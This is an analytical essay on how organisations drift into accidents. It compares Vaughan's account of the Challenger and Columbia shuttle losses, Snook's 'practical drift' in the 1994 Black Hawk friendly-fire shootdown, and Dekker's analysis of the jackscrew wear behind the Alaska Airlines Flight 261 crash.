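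So the four levels were not independent barriers. If the engineers' first analysis was wrong, three further reviews of it were unlikely to reveal the error, and each approval made the analysis look better supported. NASA's safety staff also lacked independence, since they relied on the agency for money and authority and could not run their own tests. An outside safety panel had more freedom, but it inspected infrequently and heard only about problems that engineers already considered serious.

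Vaughan contrasts structural secrecy with deliberate concealment, which she rejects as an explanation because everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings. Her claim about what everyone knew is too strong. The Commission quotes the chief of the astronaut office, John Young, calling the joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". NASA's chief engineer said that if he had known in 1982 that the seal had no reliable backup, he would have insisted on a new design. But headquarters had approved a flight in 1984 with erosion on the agenda, and in August 1985 it received a briefing on the problem. The Commission thought the briefing was detailed enough that it should have stopped the next launch.

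Top officials apparently never learned from the reviews how worried people lower down had become. Officials at Levels I and II did not know about the launch constraint or its six waivers. The Commission found no mention of O-ring trouble in several inches of readiness papers for *Challenger*'s last flight. A clerical mistake contributed to this omission. In December 1985 Thiokol had asked Marshall to close its O-ring problem reports, although it was still looking for a solution. Mulloy testified that he rejected the idea, but on 23 January, five days before the launch, someone marked the problem closed, so the quality staff did not raise it.

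### Did managers override a known danger?

A simpler reading of the same events is that managers knew the joint was dangerous and flew anyway. The Commission called the launch decision "flawed", and one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, because NASA had treated each safe flight as a reason to lower the standard. According to *Power to Explore*, Marshall's official history, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and failed to prevent a predictable accident.

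Some documents support this reading. Since December 1982, NASA's list of critical items had given "loss of mission, vehicle and crew" as the effect of a leak in the joint. On 31 July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice president in a memo that if the 51-B failure recurred in a field joint, it could kill the crew. Ebeling told his colleagues that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seal, though he admitted to the Commission that he had not said so "to the right people".

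The strongest evidence concerns the evening before the launch, when forecasters expected temperatures in the twenties. On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest flight so far. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch and might keep the shuttle grounded until April. Thiokol's people then left the line to talk in private. Boisjoly testified that he and a colleague argued against launching until nobody was listening. A senior vice president told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company reversed its recommendation.

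Boisjoly and Lund both testified that the burden of proof switched that night. Thiokol normally had to show that the booster was ready to fly, but now it had to prove that the booster would fail, and it could not. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay while his company conferred. According to Aerossurance, his later book *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* accuses some people at NASA and Thiokol of being untruthful in the months after the accident.

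Vaughan had started from much the same view as the critics. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that she chose NASA because it looked like a typical case of misconduct, with "amoral, calculating managers". She changed her mind in the National Archives. According to Aerossurance, she used 122,000 pages of NASA documents, 160 interviews conducted for the Commission, and interviews of her own. She closely studied the three most controversial apparent rule violations and found that all of them complied with NASA's rules. The Commission, for instance, had taken "waiver" to mean that managers were disregarding a requirement, but it was a formal procedure. In her view, nobody was playing Russian roulette, because engineers and managers had analyses that convinced them it was safe to fly.

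The conduct of the people who later opposed the launch partly supports her. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions, meaning conditions within past experience. McDonald signed Thiokol's request in December 1985 to close the O-ring problem. The charts that Thiokol showed NASA on the evening before the launch came partly from earlier presentations that had supported flying. When someone pointed out that hot gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, Boisjoly could not quantify his concern.

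Better use of the existing data would have helped him. The managers compared temperatures only among flights with damage, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F and showed no pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on only three of the twenty warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been about 1 in 300. Aerossurance notes that it is unclear how much of this data anyone had gathered in one place by then. The managers could therefore have discovered the danger more easily than they believed, but this does not show that they knew about it.

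Vaughan's finding about the rules does not cover every case. NASA's procedures required Marshall to report launch constraints to Level II, and Marshall did not. When Thiokol engineer Brian Russell was asked why he had requested closure of a problem the company had not solved, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." His answer suggests pressure to clear old items from a list more than a shared belief that the joint was safe.

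The two readings are easier to reconcile if they apply to different periods. From 1981 to 1985, most of the people involved, including later opponents of the launch, accepted each new level of damage on the basis of an analysis, and normalization explains this better than recklessness. On the evening before the launch, some engineers recognised a danger, and managers overruled them. Normalization helps explain why the managers found the warning unconvincing, since it contradicted a judgement that they and the engineers had made many times. It does not excuse them for demanding proof of failure, or for keeping the disagreement from the officials above them. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have objected to the launch if he had known how many of Thiokol's engineers opposed it.

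### Columbia and the foam strikes

Seventeen years later NASA lost another shuttle to a fault it had tolerated since the first flight. According to AIChE's *Columbia Case History*, a piece of insulating foam about 20 inches square broke off *Columbia*'s external fuel tank about 82 seconds after launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. At a press conference a few days later, the shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a similar piece of foam and said he doubted that it could have been the cause, adding, "We were comfortable with it."

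The design specifications permitted neither foam strikes on the shuttle nor O-ring erosion. But Vaughan points out in her chapter in *NASA Cultures* that NASA had normalized the foam problem before the first launch. Its engineers expected the heat-resistant tiles to suffer some damage on every flight and had budgeted for replacing them. When foam damaged tiles in 1981, they classified the damage as a maintenance issue. This may be why she found no worried memos about foam like those about the O-rings, even though foam strikes also became more serious over the years.

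The analysis before the Columbia accident was also weaker. Before Challenger, Thiokol had at least calculated how much erosion an O-ring could withstand. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that shuttle safety staff frequently accepted critical risks without supporting analysis, even when they had the tools to do better. Evidently, people can keep accepting warning signs as normal even when analysis has become little more than a habit.

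The board adopted much of Vaughan's theory, but its support is less independent than it appears because she worked on its staff and largely wrote the chapter of its report that compares the two accidents. The board did have its own evidence, some of which resembles what happened the evening before *Challenger* launched. Engineers became concerned after the foam hit the wing, and Vaughan reports that NASA's hierarchy silenced them. The board also found that schedule pressure had directly affected how managers handled the strike.

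### Reforms that NASA did not make or did not keep

After *Challenger*, NASA redesigned the booster joints, moved control of the shuttle programme to headquarters, allowed engineers into every level of the readiness review and brought astronauts into management. The managers behind the flawed decisions transferred or retired early. NASA also promised to treat the shuttle as an experimental vehicle and to put safety ahead of schedule.

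The Rogers Commission asked NASA to set up a headquarters safety office with its own funding and direct authority over every safety group in the agency. NASA created the office but never put the centres' own safety organisations under it. Each of these reported to its centre's director and got its money from the activities it was supposed to check, so the people responsible for cost and schedule still had control over safety.

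Other reforms worked for a time but did not last. NASA hired more safety staff after the accident, then cut them in the 1990s and handed more of their work to contractors, so its tracking of recurring problems deteriorated. Forgetting may explain some of this, though Vaughan concedes that nobody can know how much. She puts more weight on the actions of the White House and Congress, which cut NASA's budget after an initial increase, while the new International Space Station gave the agency another schedule to keep. NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, adopted the slogan "faster, better, cheaper". Each safe flight also made it easier to believe that the shuttle was operational after all and needed less checking.

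In 1996, seven years before *Columbia*, Vaughan wrote that economic strain had returned to NASA and that few of the leaders who had learned from *Challenger* were still there. She had identified the pressure that the board later blamed, though she did not predict a foam strike or a date.

Vaughan thinks the Rogers Commission shares the responsibility, because it treated most of the problem as bad decisions and poor communication by individuals. It told NASA to match its flight rate to its resources, but NASA did not set its own budget, and the Commission made no demands of the politicians who did. The *Columbia* board explicitly named the White House and Congress. Vaughan is careful about hindsight, since a second disaster draws attention only to what went wrong, and nobody can see any accidents that the reforms prevented.

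The *Columbia* board also told NASA to change its culture but did not explain how. On 16 December 2003 the agency advertised for a contractor to do it and asked for proposals by 6 January, a deadline it later extended by ten days. It wanted data on cultural change within six months, in time for the planned return to flight. The winning firm began with a staff survey, which 40% of employees answered, and concentrated on teaching managers to listen and engineers to speak up. When Vaughan wrote *System Effects*, the programme had not yet dealt with schedule pressure.

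## How daily practice comes apart from written rules

Vaughan found that people at NASA mostly followed their procedures before the *Challenger* accident. Scott Snook studied an accident in which several groups had stopped working the way the procedures assumed, usually for sensible reasons. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in clear weather over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Snook attributed the accident to *practical drift*, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

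### Two dimensions and four states

One dimension of Snook's scheme is whether people act by the rule, following the procedure, or by the task, doing whatever gets the job in front of them done. The other is coupling, how strongly and quickly one group's actions affect another's. Coupling can change within minutes, as when two hospital wards that have had little to do with each other all week both need the same ventilator.

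The two dimensions combine to give four states. *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) and *Practical drift and writing safety rules* (Leemann, 2011) describe these states, drawing on Snook's book. A state is stable when the way people act suits how much they depend on each other at the time.

| State | People act by | Coupling | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | The rule | Tight | Yes |
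| Engineered | The rule | Loose | No |
| Applied | The task | Loose | Yes |
| Failed | The task | Tight | No |

In the designed state, planners write rules for an imagined worst case, in which every group depends on the others. Leemann, who worked in industrial safety for decades, adds that planners tend to write too much because they don't want anyone to trace an accident to a gap in their procedure.

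The organisation enters the engineered state when it starts work. People follow the rules, but on an ordinary day the groups hardly affect each other and many of the precautions look pointless. As people gain experience, they adjust the rules to fit the job. This process, called practical drift, moves the organisation into the applied state, where it may stay for years. Workers ask a colleague how to do something instead of looking it up, and the written rules become harder to defend as more days pass without incident.

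Then a rare event suddenly makes the groups depend on each other. Their habits have not changed, but those habits were suited to loose coupling, so the organisation is now in the failed state. Managers usually respond by tightening the rules, which starts the cycle again with procedures even further from ordinary work. Snook concludes that "the tighter the rules, the greater the potential for sizable practical drift", which is awkward for accident investigators because they tend to recommend more rules.

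Rasmussen's cost and effort gradients could explain why people stop following the rules. SINTEF's *Organisational Accidents and Resilient Organisations*, a Norwegian research report, discusses both Rasmussen's theory and Snook's in its chapter on conflicting objectives. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a post to a mailing list, the safety researcher Peter Ladkin (2025) complains that Snook made central use of Rasmussen's idea without crediting him. But Snook's scheme also addresses why a practice that has been safe for years can become dangerous in a few minutes, which the gradients don't explain.

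### What each group had adapted

After the Gulf War of 1991, a coalition banned Iraqi aircraft from the airspace north of the 36th parallel to protect Kurdish refugees and relief workers. Air Force fighters patrolled this no-fly zone, while Army Black Hawks carried people and supplies to places inside it. Controllers aboard an AWACS, a large radar aircraft, tracked them all. One controller handled aircraft flying to and from the zone, and another handled aircraft inside it. An officer on board, called the Airborne Command Element, could stop fighters from attacking.

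*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, describes an operation that had run for more than three years without an accident. By then, daily practice differed in several ways from what an outsider would have expected.

| Group | What others would expect | What the group did | Why it had worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter crews | Enter the zone only after fighters have searched it | Flew in ahead of the fighters | They made frequent trips and usually stayed near the border |
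| Helicopter crews | Switch to the zone's radio frequency | Stayed on the frequency for the journey there | The controller who handled them used it too |
| AWACS controllers | Pass each aircraft to the zone controller at the border | Left helicopters with the first controller | It saved two handovers on a short visit |
| F-15 squadron | Know the helicopters' flight schedule | Flew without it | F-15s did not fly the low-level missions on which they might meet helicopters |

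The radio arrangement had some justification. The fighters had new anti-jamming radios and the Black Hawks did not, so someone had presented the arrangement to the commander as a safety measure. The standing order for the airspace required F-15 pilots to turn off the anti-jamming mode when talking to several types of aircraft that lacked it, but it did not list the Black Hawk. A helicopter crew that changed frequency as required still could not have talked to an F-15.

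### The morning of 14 April

The two Black Hawks entered the zone about an hour before the fighters and landed at Zakhu, near the border. Half an hour later their crews told the first controller that they were leaving for "Lima", the code name for Irbil, a town deep inside the zone. He did not know which town that was, did not look it up, and assumed the helicopters would stay near the border. Mountains then hid them from radar, and the symbol that identified them disappeared from the controllers' screens.

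The AWACS crew was working together for the first time. Two experienced staff members had come along to help, but one took a break in the galley and the other read a book and napped.

Two minutes after the F-15s entered the zone, the lead pilot detected something flying low and slowly. He suddenly depended on groups he normally had little to do with. He called the AWACS, and the controllers replied they had no contact there. When he called again, the first controller confirmed a contact but did not mention that it might be friendly. An electronic identity check failed because the helicopters were still transmitting the code for flights outside the zone. Their crews did not know there was a separate code for inside it. Another check, which should have worked with either code, showed a friendly response for one second and then none for the next four or five.

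The lead pilot flew past the helicopters to identify them. He had received little training in recognising Army helicopters, mostly from photographs taken on the ground, and these two carried extra fuel tanks that made them resemble the Russian-built Hinds that Iraq flew. He identified them as Hinds and asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two". He later testified that he meant only that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took it as confirmation. Neither pilot consulted the Airborne Command Element before they fired.

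### Relying on a rule that others have left

Snook's most distinctive claim is that people in the applied state know their own group has adapted the rules but assume that other groups still follow them. For example, the father who switches off the pool alarm relies on his sister to watch the water, while she goes to answer the telephone because she relies on the alarm. Either could safely relax if the other stayed vigilant, or if each knew what the other was doing.

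The F-15 pilots expected no friendly helicopters in the zone. The standing order barred allied aircraft from entering before them, and almost everyone involved had told them there were none. An official exception let the Black Hawks enter early because they flew to Zakhu so often, but nobody had told the fighter pilots about it. The Airborne Command Element expected pilots to ask him for guidance before attacking, as the rules of engagement required.

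People use written rules to predict what others will do as well as to decide what to do themselves, so an outdated rule can mislead them badly. Suppose, using invented figures, that friendly helicopters fly in ahead of the fighters on one day in ten, and an Iraqi helicopter does so on one day in a thousand. A pilot who trusts the rule that fighters go in first will assume that any helicopter he meets during the search is Iraqi, when about 99 out of 100 of them would be friendly.

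So the early flights were dangerous mainly because the fighter pilots did not know about them. The commanders could have banned the flights, or kept the exception and told the pilots.

The search, the handover, the radio and the flight schedule look like separate barriers against friendly fire. They may all have worked well for aeroplanes, but each was weak for helicopters. An average failure rate over all flights would not have shown this, just as an average did not show the effect of the family's garden party.

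### When leaving the rule makes work safer

People often have good reason to depart from written rules. Ladkin points out that people sometimes have to adapt a task to make it possible. The AWACS controllers had no written procedure for helicopters inside the zone, so they had to adapt what they did with aeroplanes. In *The dark knights*, Steen, Norman and Bergstrom (2024) describe a similar need for airline captains to balance strict adherence to formal duty against flexibility. They also worry that relying on this kind of resilience can become normal.

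The best example from the operation over Iraq is the F-16 squadron, whose leader made a special effort to get the helicopter schedule because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet helicopters. This was also a local adaptation, and it made his pilots' work safer. But the commander of the whole operation flew with that squadron, saw the schedule at its briefings, and assumed that every squadron received it. The adaptation therefore hid the fact that another squadron did not.

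Aviation safety writers later gave "practical drift" a different meaning. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation describes it as movement in either direction along a line between following every written rule and having an accident, with safety improving as an organisation moves back toward the rules. This gives managers a simple way to judge an adaptation, but it assumes that the rules are right. The radio case shows that they may be wrong, and in Snook's scheme people cannot keep following rules that don't suit their daily work.

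Snook's account suggests a better test. For each departure from a rule, a manager can ask which other groups rely on the abandoned step and whether they know it is gone. If a crew stops filling in a form that nobody reads, no other group is relying on it. The early helicopter flights fail the test because the fighter pilots relied on the zone being empty.

The test is much weaker when the dependence has not yet arisen. While the helicopters stayed near the border, a manager could reasonably have concluded that the choice of controller for the helicopters made no difference to the F-15 pilots. It began to matter when the helicopters flew to Irbil. Snook's scheme can be used to explain this afterwards, but not to predict which groups will suddenly depend on each other, or when.

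It is also hard to say how often adaptations of this kind end badly. Bisbey noted in 2014 that practical drift lacked direct empirical research and that everything known about it came from accidents. Organisations whose shortcuts work well for decades do not become case studies. She proposed measuring whether teams share an accurate picture of each other's work, which researchers could do before anything goes wrong, but she did not test the idea.

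### Where other investigators disagree

An Air Force accident board had 42 days to investigate. It blamed a chain of events that began with unclear guidance from the task force and ended with the two pilots' mistakes. One Air Force official counted more than 130 separate mistakes. The military then investigated 14 officers. One stood trial and was acquitted, ten received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and three faced no action.

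Congress's audit office, GAO, interviewed more than 160 people and was less satisfied with the board's treatment of the pilots. Its report, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), criticises the board for leaving out the pilots' duty to report an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element. A representative of the board told GAO that such reports "may not have been common practice". That sounds like practical drift, but the director of operations had repeated the reporting requirement about a week before the accident, after F-15 pilots at first ignored an instruction to break off an intercept. Officials told GAO that F-15 pilots had a discipline problem and that their rivalry with F-16 pilots had intensified.

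Poor discipline may explain why the pilots were so quick to shoot at two slow helicopters that posed no threat to them. Snook also mentions the rivalry and the fact that peacetime pilots rarely get a chance at combat. None of these factors explains why the pilots did not know about the Black Hawks, and Snook's account is more useful on that question.

Snook attributes the missing handover to a broken computer terminal that had interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her colleagues reply that controllers normally left helicopters with the first controller even when the two sat side by side. Their explanation fits the idea of drift better than Snook's own does. They suggest that the practice probably developed because it was more efficient, but they don't document when or how it changed.

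Much of what happened did not depart from written procedure. Nobody had written a handover procedure for helicopters, the early flights had official permission, and the commander knew about the radio frequency. "Uncoupling of practice from written procedure" therefore describes some of the most important adaptations poorly, although Snook's point about mistaken assumptions still applies to them.

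Leveson and colleagues mainly fault the levels above for failing to monitor and coordinate these adaptations. When the operation's mission changed in 1991, the military abolished the post that linked the Army's headquarters with the Air Force's and did not replace it. Six months before the accident, helicopter pilots complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often, and said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighters. They got new radios only after the accident. The groups were less separate, and the danger less hidden, than the idea of a quiet applied state suggests.

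In *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort*, Ladkin and Stuphorn (2004) compared Snook's causal analysis with their own, which they built from the accident board's executive summary. Ladkin later called Snook's analysis "hopeless" in a post that gives no details. But an analysis based on the board's summary can inherit the board's omissions.

These disagreements lead to different remedies. Following Snook, Leemann advises watching people work before writing a procedure and letting them help design it. Leveson and colleagues want someone to check that local adaptations have not moved operations beyond safe limits. The military made hundreds of changes after the accident, which, according to Snook's theory, might only have created the conditions for the next round of drift. But one change added the Black Hawks' flight times to the daily orders, so that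 fighter pilots would no longer have to infer from a rule where the helicopters were.

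## How the organisations meant to protect a system drift with it

After the shootdown over Iraq, Leveson and colleagues wanted someone higher up to check that local adaptations stayed within safe limits. Dekker adds that the people higher up adapt too. Regulators, manufacturers and maintenance committees are also short of time and money, and they look at the same reassuring record as the company they oversee does, so their idea of what is acceptable shifts with the company's practice. Dekker's main example is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific off California on 31 January 2000, killing all 88 people aboard.

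### One nut and five features of drift

The aircraft belonged to the MD-80 family, which McDonnell Douglas had developed from the DC-9 of 1965. To keep the aircraft level, a motor raises or lowers the front edge of the horizontal tail by turning a long vertical screw, the jackscrew, inside a nut. The nut is made of softer metal than the screw, so the nut is the part that wears, and grease slows the wear. The US accident investigators, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), found that about 90% of the thread inside the nut had worn away before the rest sheared off. The NTSB's *Loss of Control and Impact with Pacific Ocean, Alaska Airlines Flight 261* (2003) reports that the thread had worn, on average, about twelve times as fast as expected since the last measurement.

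Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) lists five features of drift. The first two are familiar from Rasmussen and Vaughan: scarcity and competition create pressure, and change happens in small steps. The third is sensitivity to starting conditions, where a modest early choice can have large effects much later. For example, the older DC-8 had two jackscrews, but the DC-9 had one, with a tube running through it as a backup. The safety of the tail then depended heavily on how well airlines maintained a single nut. The nut had two parallel threads, which Boeing counted as redundancy, but both carried the load and wore away together.

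The fourth feature is unruly technology, which behaves differently in service from how its designers predicted. By early 1967, airlines had reported six DC-9 jackscrews wearing about six to seven times as fast as expected. Douglas responded with tougher materials and a new inspection. The last feature is the contribution of protective structures. The committees, approvals and inspections set up to prevent an accident can help cause it.

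### Small steps and one large one

Douglas's original 1964 standard called for greasing the jackscrew every 300 to 350 flight hours, but the planning documents Douglas later gave airlines allowed 600 to 900. Mechanics also had to check for wear by loading the tail and measuring how far the screw moved within the nut. More movement, or "end play", means thinner threads, and the limit was 0.040 inches. The NTSB reconstructed Alaska's intervals from the airline's maintenance records.

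| Date | Greasing, flight hours | Multiple of previous interval | Wear check, flight hours | Multiple of previous interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1985 | 700 | – | 5,000 | – |
| March 1987 | 500 | 0.7 | 5,000 | – |
| July 1988 | 1,000 | 2.0 | about 6,400 | 1.3 |
| February 1991 | 1,200 | 1.2 | about 6,400 | – |
| December 1994 | 1,600 | 1.3 | about 6,400 | – |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | 1.6 | about 9,550 | 1.5 |

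The final greasing interval was more than seven times Douglas's upper figure from 1964 and more than three and a half times Alaska's own figure from 1985. Most of the steps were fairly small, but the one in 1988 doubled the interval. Dekker's paper gives 1,000 hours for 1987, where the NTSB gives 500, so in his version no step after 1985 exceeds a factor of 1.6 and the history looks smoother than it was. The interval between wear checks nearly doubled, which is serious, but Dekker describes it as nearly quadrupling, from 2,500 hours to 9,550. His starting figure was the spacing of the major inspection called the C check, and Alaska's records show the wear check at every other C check from the start.

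The doubling in 1988 came from a reorganisation. Airlines bundle maintenance tasks into packages, from the frequent A check to the roughly annual C check. Alaska abolished its B check and moved the greasing to every eighth A check. That instruction stayed the same for eight years, but the interval between A checks rose from 125 hours to 150 and then 200, which lengthened the greasing interval by 60%.

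Something similar happened to the wear check in 1996, when the C check moved from every 13 months to every 15. The calendar time between wear checks grew by 15%. But a nut wears with flight hours, and the flight hours between checks grew by 49% because the airline was also flying its aircraft more. Alaska was the only US airline that set no flight-hour limit for either task.

Limiting the size of each step would not necessarily have helped. Alaska Airlines' maintenance programme allowed it to lengthen certain periodic checks by up to 10% without asking the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines. Because the 10% applied to the current interval rather than the original one, eight such increases would more than double the time between checks.

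The greasing and the wear check also backed each other up, since a wear check could reveal a missed greasing. In 1987 mechanics were due to grease a jackscrew ten times between wear checks. By 1996 this had fallen to fewer than four, and one missed greasing left the jackscrew on old grease for about 5,100 hours, up from 1,000. The longer interval was harmful because it left much less room for a mistake. The NTSB thought that proper greasing remained effective for the full 2,550 hours between greasings, because otherwise nuts would have worn out across Alaska's fleet.

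### Approvals that relied on each other

The manufacturer's recommendation had moved further than the airline's practice. In 1996 McDonnell Douglas issued planning documents that set the greasing interval at 3,600 hours. They were based on the work of an industry committee and an FAA-chaired review board. The board's chairman testified that reliability data from airlines and the manufacturer supported the change. But the board had extended the C check as a package, without analysing each task. Nobody considered the earlier interval of 600 to 900 hours, and the manufacturer's design engineers did not know about the new one.

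Alaska justified its last extension, to 2,550 hours, by citing the 3,600-hour figure to its FAA inspector, who accepted it. The new interval looked cautious next to 3,600 hours, but it was about three to four times as long as the earlier recommendation. The airline, the manufacturer and the regulator had each approved a longer interval, but as with NASA's four levels of review, nobody had independently tested the judgement they all relied on.

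The available data would probably have reassured the committee. In a survey McDonnell Douglas published in 1991, airlines flying MD-80s greased the jackscrew every 804 hours on average and reported 0.0013 inches of wear per 1,000 hours, while those flying DC-9s greased it every 1,329 hours and reported 0.0011 inches. A committee member could reasonably have concluded that less frequent greasing did no harm, although an average can obscure a few aircraft that are getting no grease at all.

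The FAA approved the longer gap between C checks in 1996 after Alaska reviewed the maintenance histories of five aircraft from its fleet of just over 40. Neither the FAA nor Alaska considered the wear check separately. After the accident, the NTSB found abnormal wear on three Alaska jackscrews, including the one that failed. If three aircraft in a fleet of 40 have a problem, a random sample of five will miss all of them about two times in three.

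There is good evidence that the regulator, the FAA, was short of resources. In October 1998 it introduced a new system for overseeing airlines, and its former principal inspector for Alaska Airlines testified that the paperwork left so little time for inspections that "nobody was out there looking at the carrier". In November 1999, eleven weeks before Flight 261 crashed, a supervisor in the FAA's Seattle office asked headquarters for more staff. He wrote that Alaska kept complaining about slow service, that his office had rushed some approvals, and that the airline's risk of an accident was rising.

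The supervisor's memo supports Dekker's claim that scarcity affects regulators too. It fits less well with his description of drift as a slow change that insiders often miss, because much of the decline in inspections followed a single reorganisation and the supervisor saw the danger clearly. However, the NTSB concluded that FAA surveillance had been deficient for at least several years, so the new system may have worsened an older problem.

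The records document the drift in greasing intervals much better than the airline's motives for it. Greasing takes an aircraft out of service, so competition is a plausible reason for doing it less often. But the NTSB could not determine what justification, if any, Alaska had offered for its extensions in 1988, 1991 and 1994.

### Why incident reports missed the change

An incident is a departure from what people expect, so when expectations change, the same event may no longer count as an incident. On the day of the crash, the aircraft had flown nearly 9,000 hours since its last wear check. The check would have been almost 4,000 hours overdue under Alaska Airlines' 1985 schedule, and someone might have reported it, but under the 1996 schedule it was not due until March 2000. Dekker argues that approving a longer interval removes the evidence of drift from the reporting system.

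People stopped noticing difficult working conditions for the same reason. Mechanics in San Francisco usually greased the tail in the evening, outdoors, in the basket of a lift truck, sometimes in the rain. They reached the jackscrew through two openings, the larger eight inches by seven, and a hand in the opening blocked their view of it. One mechanic wore a head lamp. Dekker asks why anyone would file a report about conditions that were the same every night.

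The wear measurements might have revealed a trend, but mechanics did not have to record results within the limits. This mattered at the aircraft's last wear check, in September 1997, when a mechanic and an inspector measured 0.040 inches of play, exactly the limit. The inspector wrote an instruction to replace the nut, but the engineering order he cited was for a different type of aircraft, and the airline had no replacement in stock. Three days later another shift measured 0.033 inches five times and crossed out the instruction, and the aircraft went back into service.

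Both readings were acceptable under the rules, and the NTSB later found that such measurements could be wrong by as much as 0.030 inches. But even the better reading, 0.033 inches, should have caused concern, because at the expected wear rate of 0.001 inches per 1,000 hours the nut would reach the 0.040-inch limit after 7,000 hours, and the next check was 9,550 hours away. Under the old 5,000-hour interval, the nut would have stayed within the limit until its next check. The limit had not changed since 1967, but it gave less protection as the checks moved further apart. The inspector told investigators he had been worried that no one would check the nut again for another two years.

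Dekker goes too far when he writes that even the manufacturer had shown no interest in the wear measurements. In 1984 the manufacturer told airlines about three jackscrews that had worn out early, probably for lack of grease. In 1990, after another early failure, it asked them for their average wear rates, and in 1991 it sent a letter repeating its advice to grease every 600 hours. Alaska was already greasing only every 1,200 hours when it received the letter, and later extended the interval twice more.

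There had been incidents, and some reports reached people who could have acted on them. This is a problem for Dekker's broader claim that accidents in very safe industries grow out of normal work and are not preceded by incidents. The reports were of little use because the people who set new intervals did not go back to them.

A low number of reports can also be misleading. *Examining the asymptote in safety progress* (Dekker and Pitzer, 2015) cites a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing between 1977 and 1991, in which fewer reported incidents went with more deaths (a correlation of −0.82). It also cites a similar pattern among airlines. One possible explanation is that people in dangerous workplaces report less, in which case extra reports would not by themselves prevent deaths. But a manager who sees reports fall still cannot assume that the work has become safer.

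### Whether anyone broke a rule

Dekker writes of the wear-check intervals that "No rules were violated, no laws broken." He is right about the intervals themselves, since the FAA approved or accepted the 1996 changes. The rules also allowed the aircraft to fly with either measurement taken in 1997. Alaska's interval of 9,550 hours exceeded the manufacturer's maximum of 7,200, but that maximum was only a recommendation. If Alaska had followed it, mechanics would have checked the nut at least 1,800 hours before the crash.

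His statement would be wrong as a description of Alaska's maintenance in general. The NTSB named insufficient lubrication as the cause of the wear and treated the longer intervals as contributing factors. It found no usable grease on the working part of the screw, although the records showed it had been greased four months earlier. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas MD-83*, a summary of the accident, notes that dry residue had plugged the passage that carries grease to the threads. The mechanic responsible for that greasing thought the job took about an hour, but Boeing, which had taken over McDonnell Douglas, estimated four and a half. He also could not remember checking for grease coming out of the top of the nut, which the general instructions required.

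Alaska Airlines also broke its own procedures in 1997, when it switched to a different grease without the required signatures and internal approval, although tests later ruled out the new grease as the cause of the wear. The tool it used to check for wear did not meet the manufacturer's specifications. When the FAA inspected the airline in April 2000, it found that staff were not following company procedures and that three senior posts required by federal regulations, including the director of safety, had no proper full-time holder. The NTSB could not establish that any of these additional problems contributed to the crash.

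A comparison with US Airways is at best suggestive evidence that Alaska was simply a badly run airline. The Seattle Times' *Many airlines lubricated jackscrews more often than Alaska* (2000) reported that US Airways greased its jackscrews about as rarely as Alaska did, yet inspectors found no reportable problems in its 62 aircraft and found problems in six of Alaska's 34. However, the NTSB later confirmed abnormal wear in only two of Alaska's surviving aircraft. If two faulty aircraft were distributed at random across both fleets, both would be Alaska's about one time in eight.

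The hurried greasing could be an example of what Snook calls practical drift. The work was awkward, no inspector had to sign it off, and a quick job looked the same as a thorough one once the panels were closed. But nobody documented how mechanics had done the job ten years earlier, so the NTSB's findings are equally consistent with training that had always been poor.

### Explanation and responsibility

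Dekker calls his view the "banality of accidents" because it traces accidents to ordinary work rather than to immoral people. This might well sound like an excuse to the relatives of the dead. The Seattle Times' *NTSB blames Alaska, FAA in Flight 261 crash* (2002) describes family members applauding when the NTSB's acting chairwoman, Carol Carmody, said that the FAA had "failed miserably".

The organisations could also use one another as an excuse. Alaska could cite the manufacturer's recommendation to grease every 3,600 hours. Boeing's *Alaska Airlines Flight 261 Submission* attributed the loss of the threads to inadequate lubrication and the operator's longer interval between wear checks. If everyone's conduct was normal, it is hard to say who should have stopped the drift.

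Dekker answers that blame and explanation serve different purposes. He accepts that listing faults gives people something to fix, but he and Pitzer argue that people who want to improve safety should ask *what* is responsible for an error instead of *who*. They add that holding people to account can encourage them to suppress bad news. This might include reports like the Seattle supervisor's memo, in which he wrote that his own office could not do its job properly.

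This answer works well for the mechanic in the lift basket, who did not choose the size of the opening or the hour of the night. It is less convincing for managers and regulators, because his conditions resulted from decisions that they had the authority to make. Local rationality also depends on a person's job. An airline planner might reasonably take years without jackscrew trouble as a sign that the interval could be longer. An FAA inspector had much less excuse for accepting that argument, because his job was to ask for evidence. People can hold him to that duty without supposing that he was lazy or corrupt. They can also hold headquarters responsible if it left an office too short of staff to perform that duty.

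The NTSB's recommendations would make it clearer who is accountable for a change. The board wanted airlines to supply technical data for each task before changing the maintenance interval for a critical part, and two FAA offices to agree in writing. It also wanted the FAA to review existing intervals against the original designers' assumptions, which would show the total change as well as the latest step.

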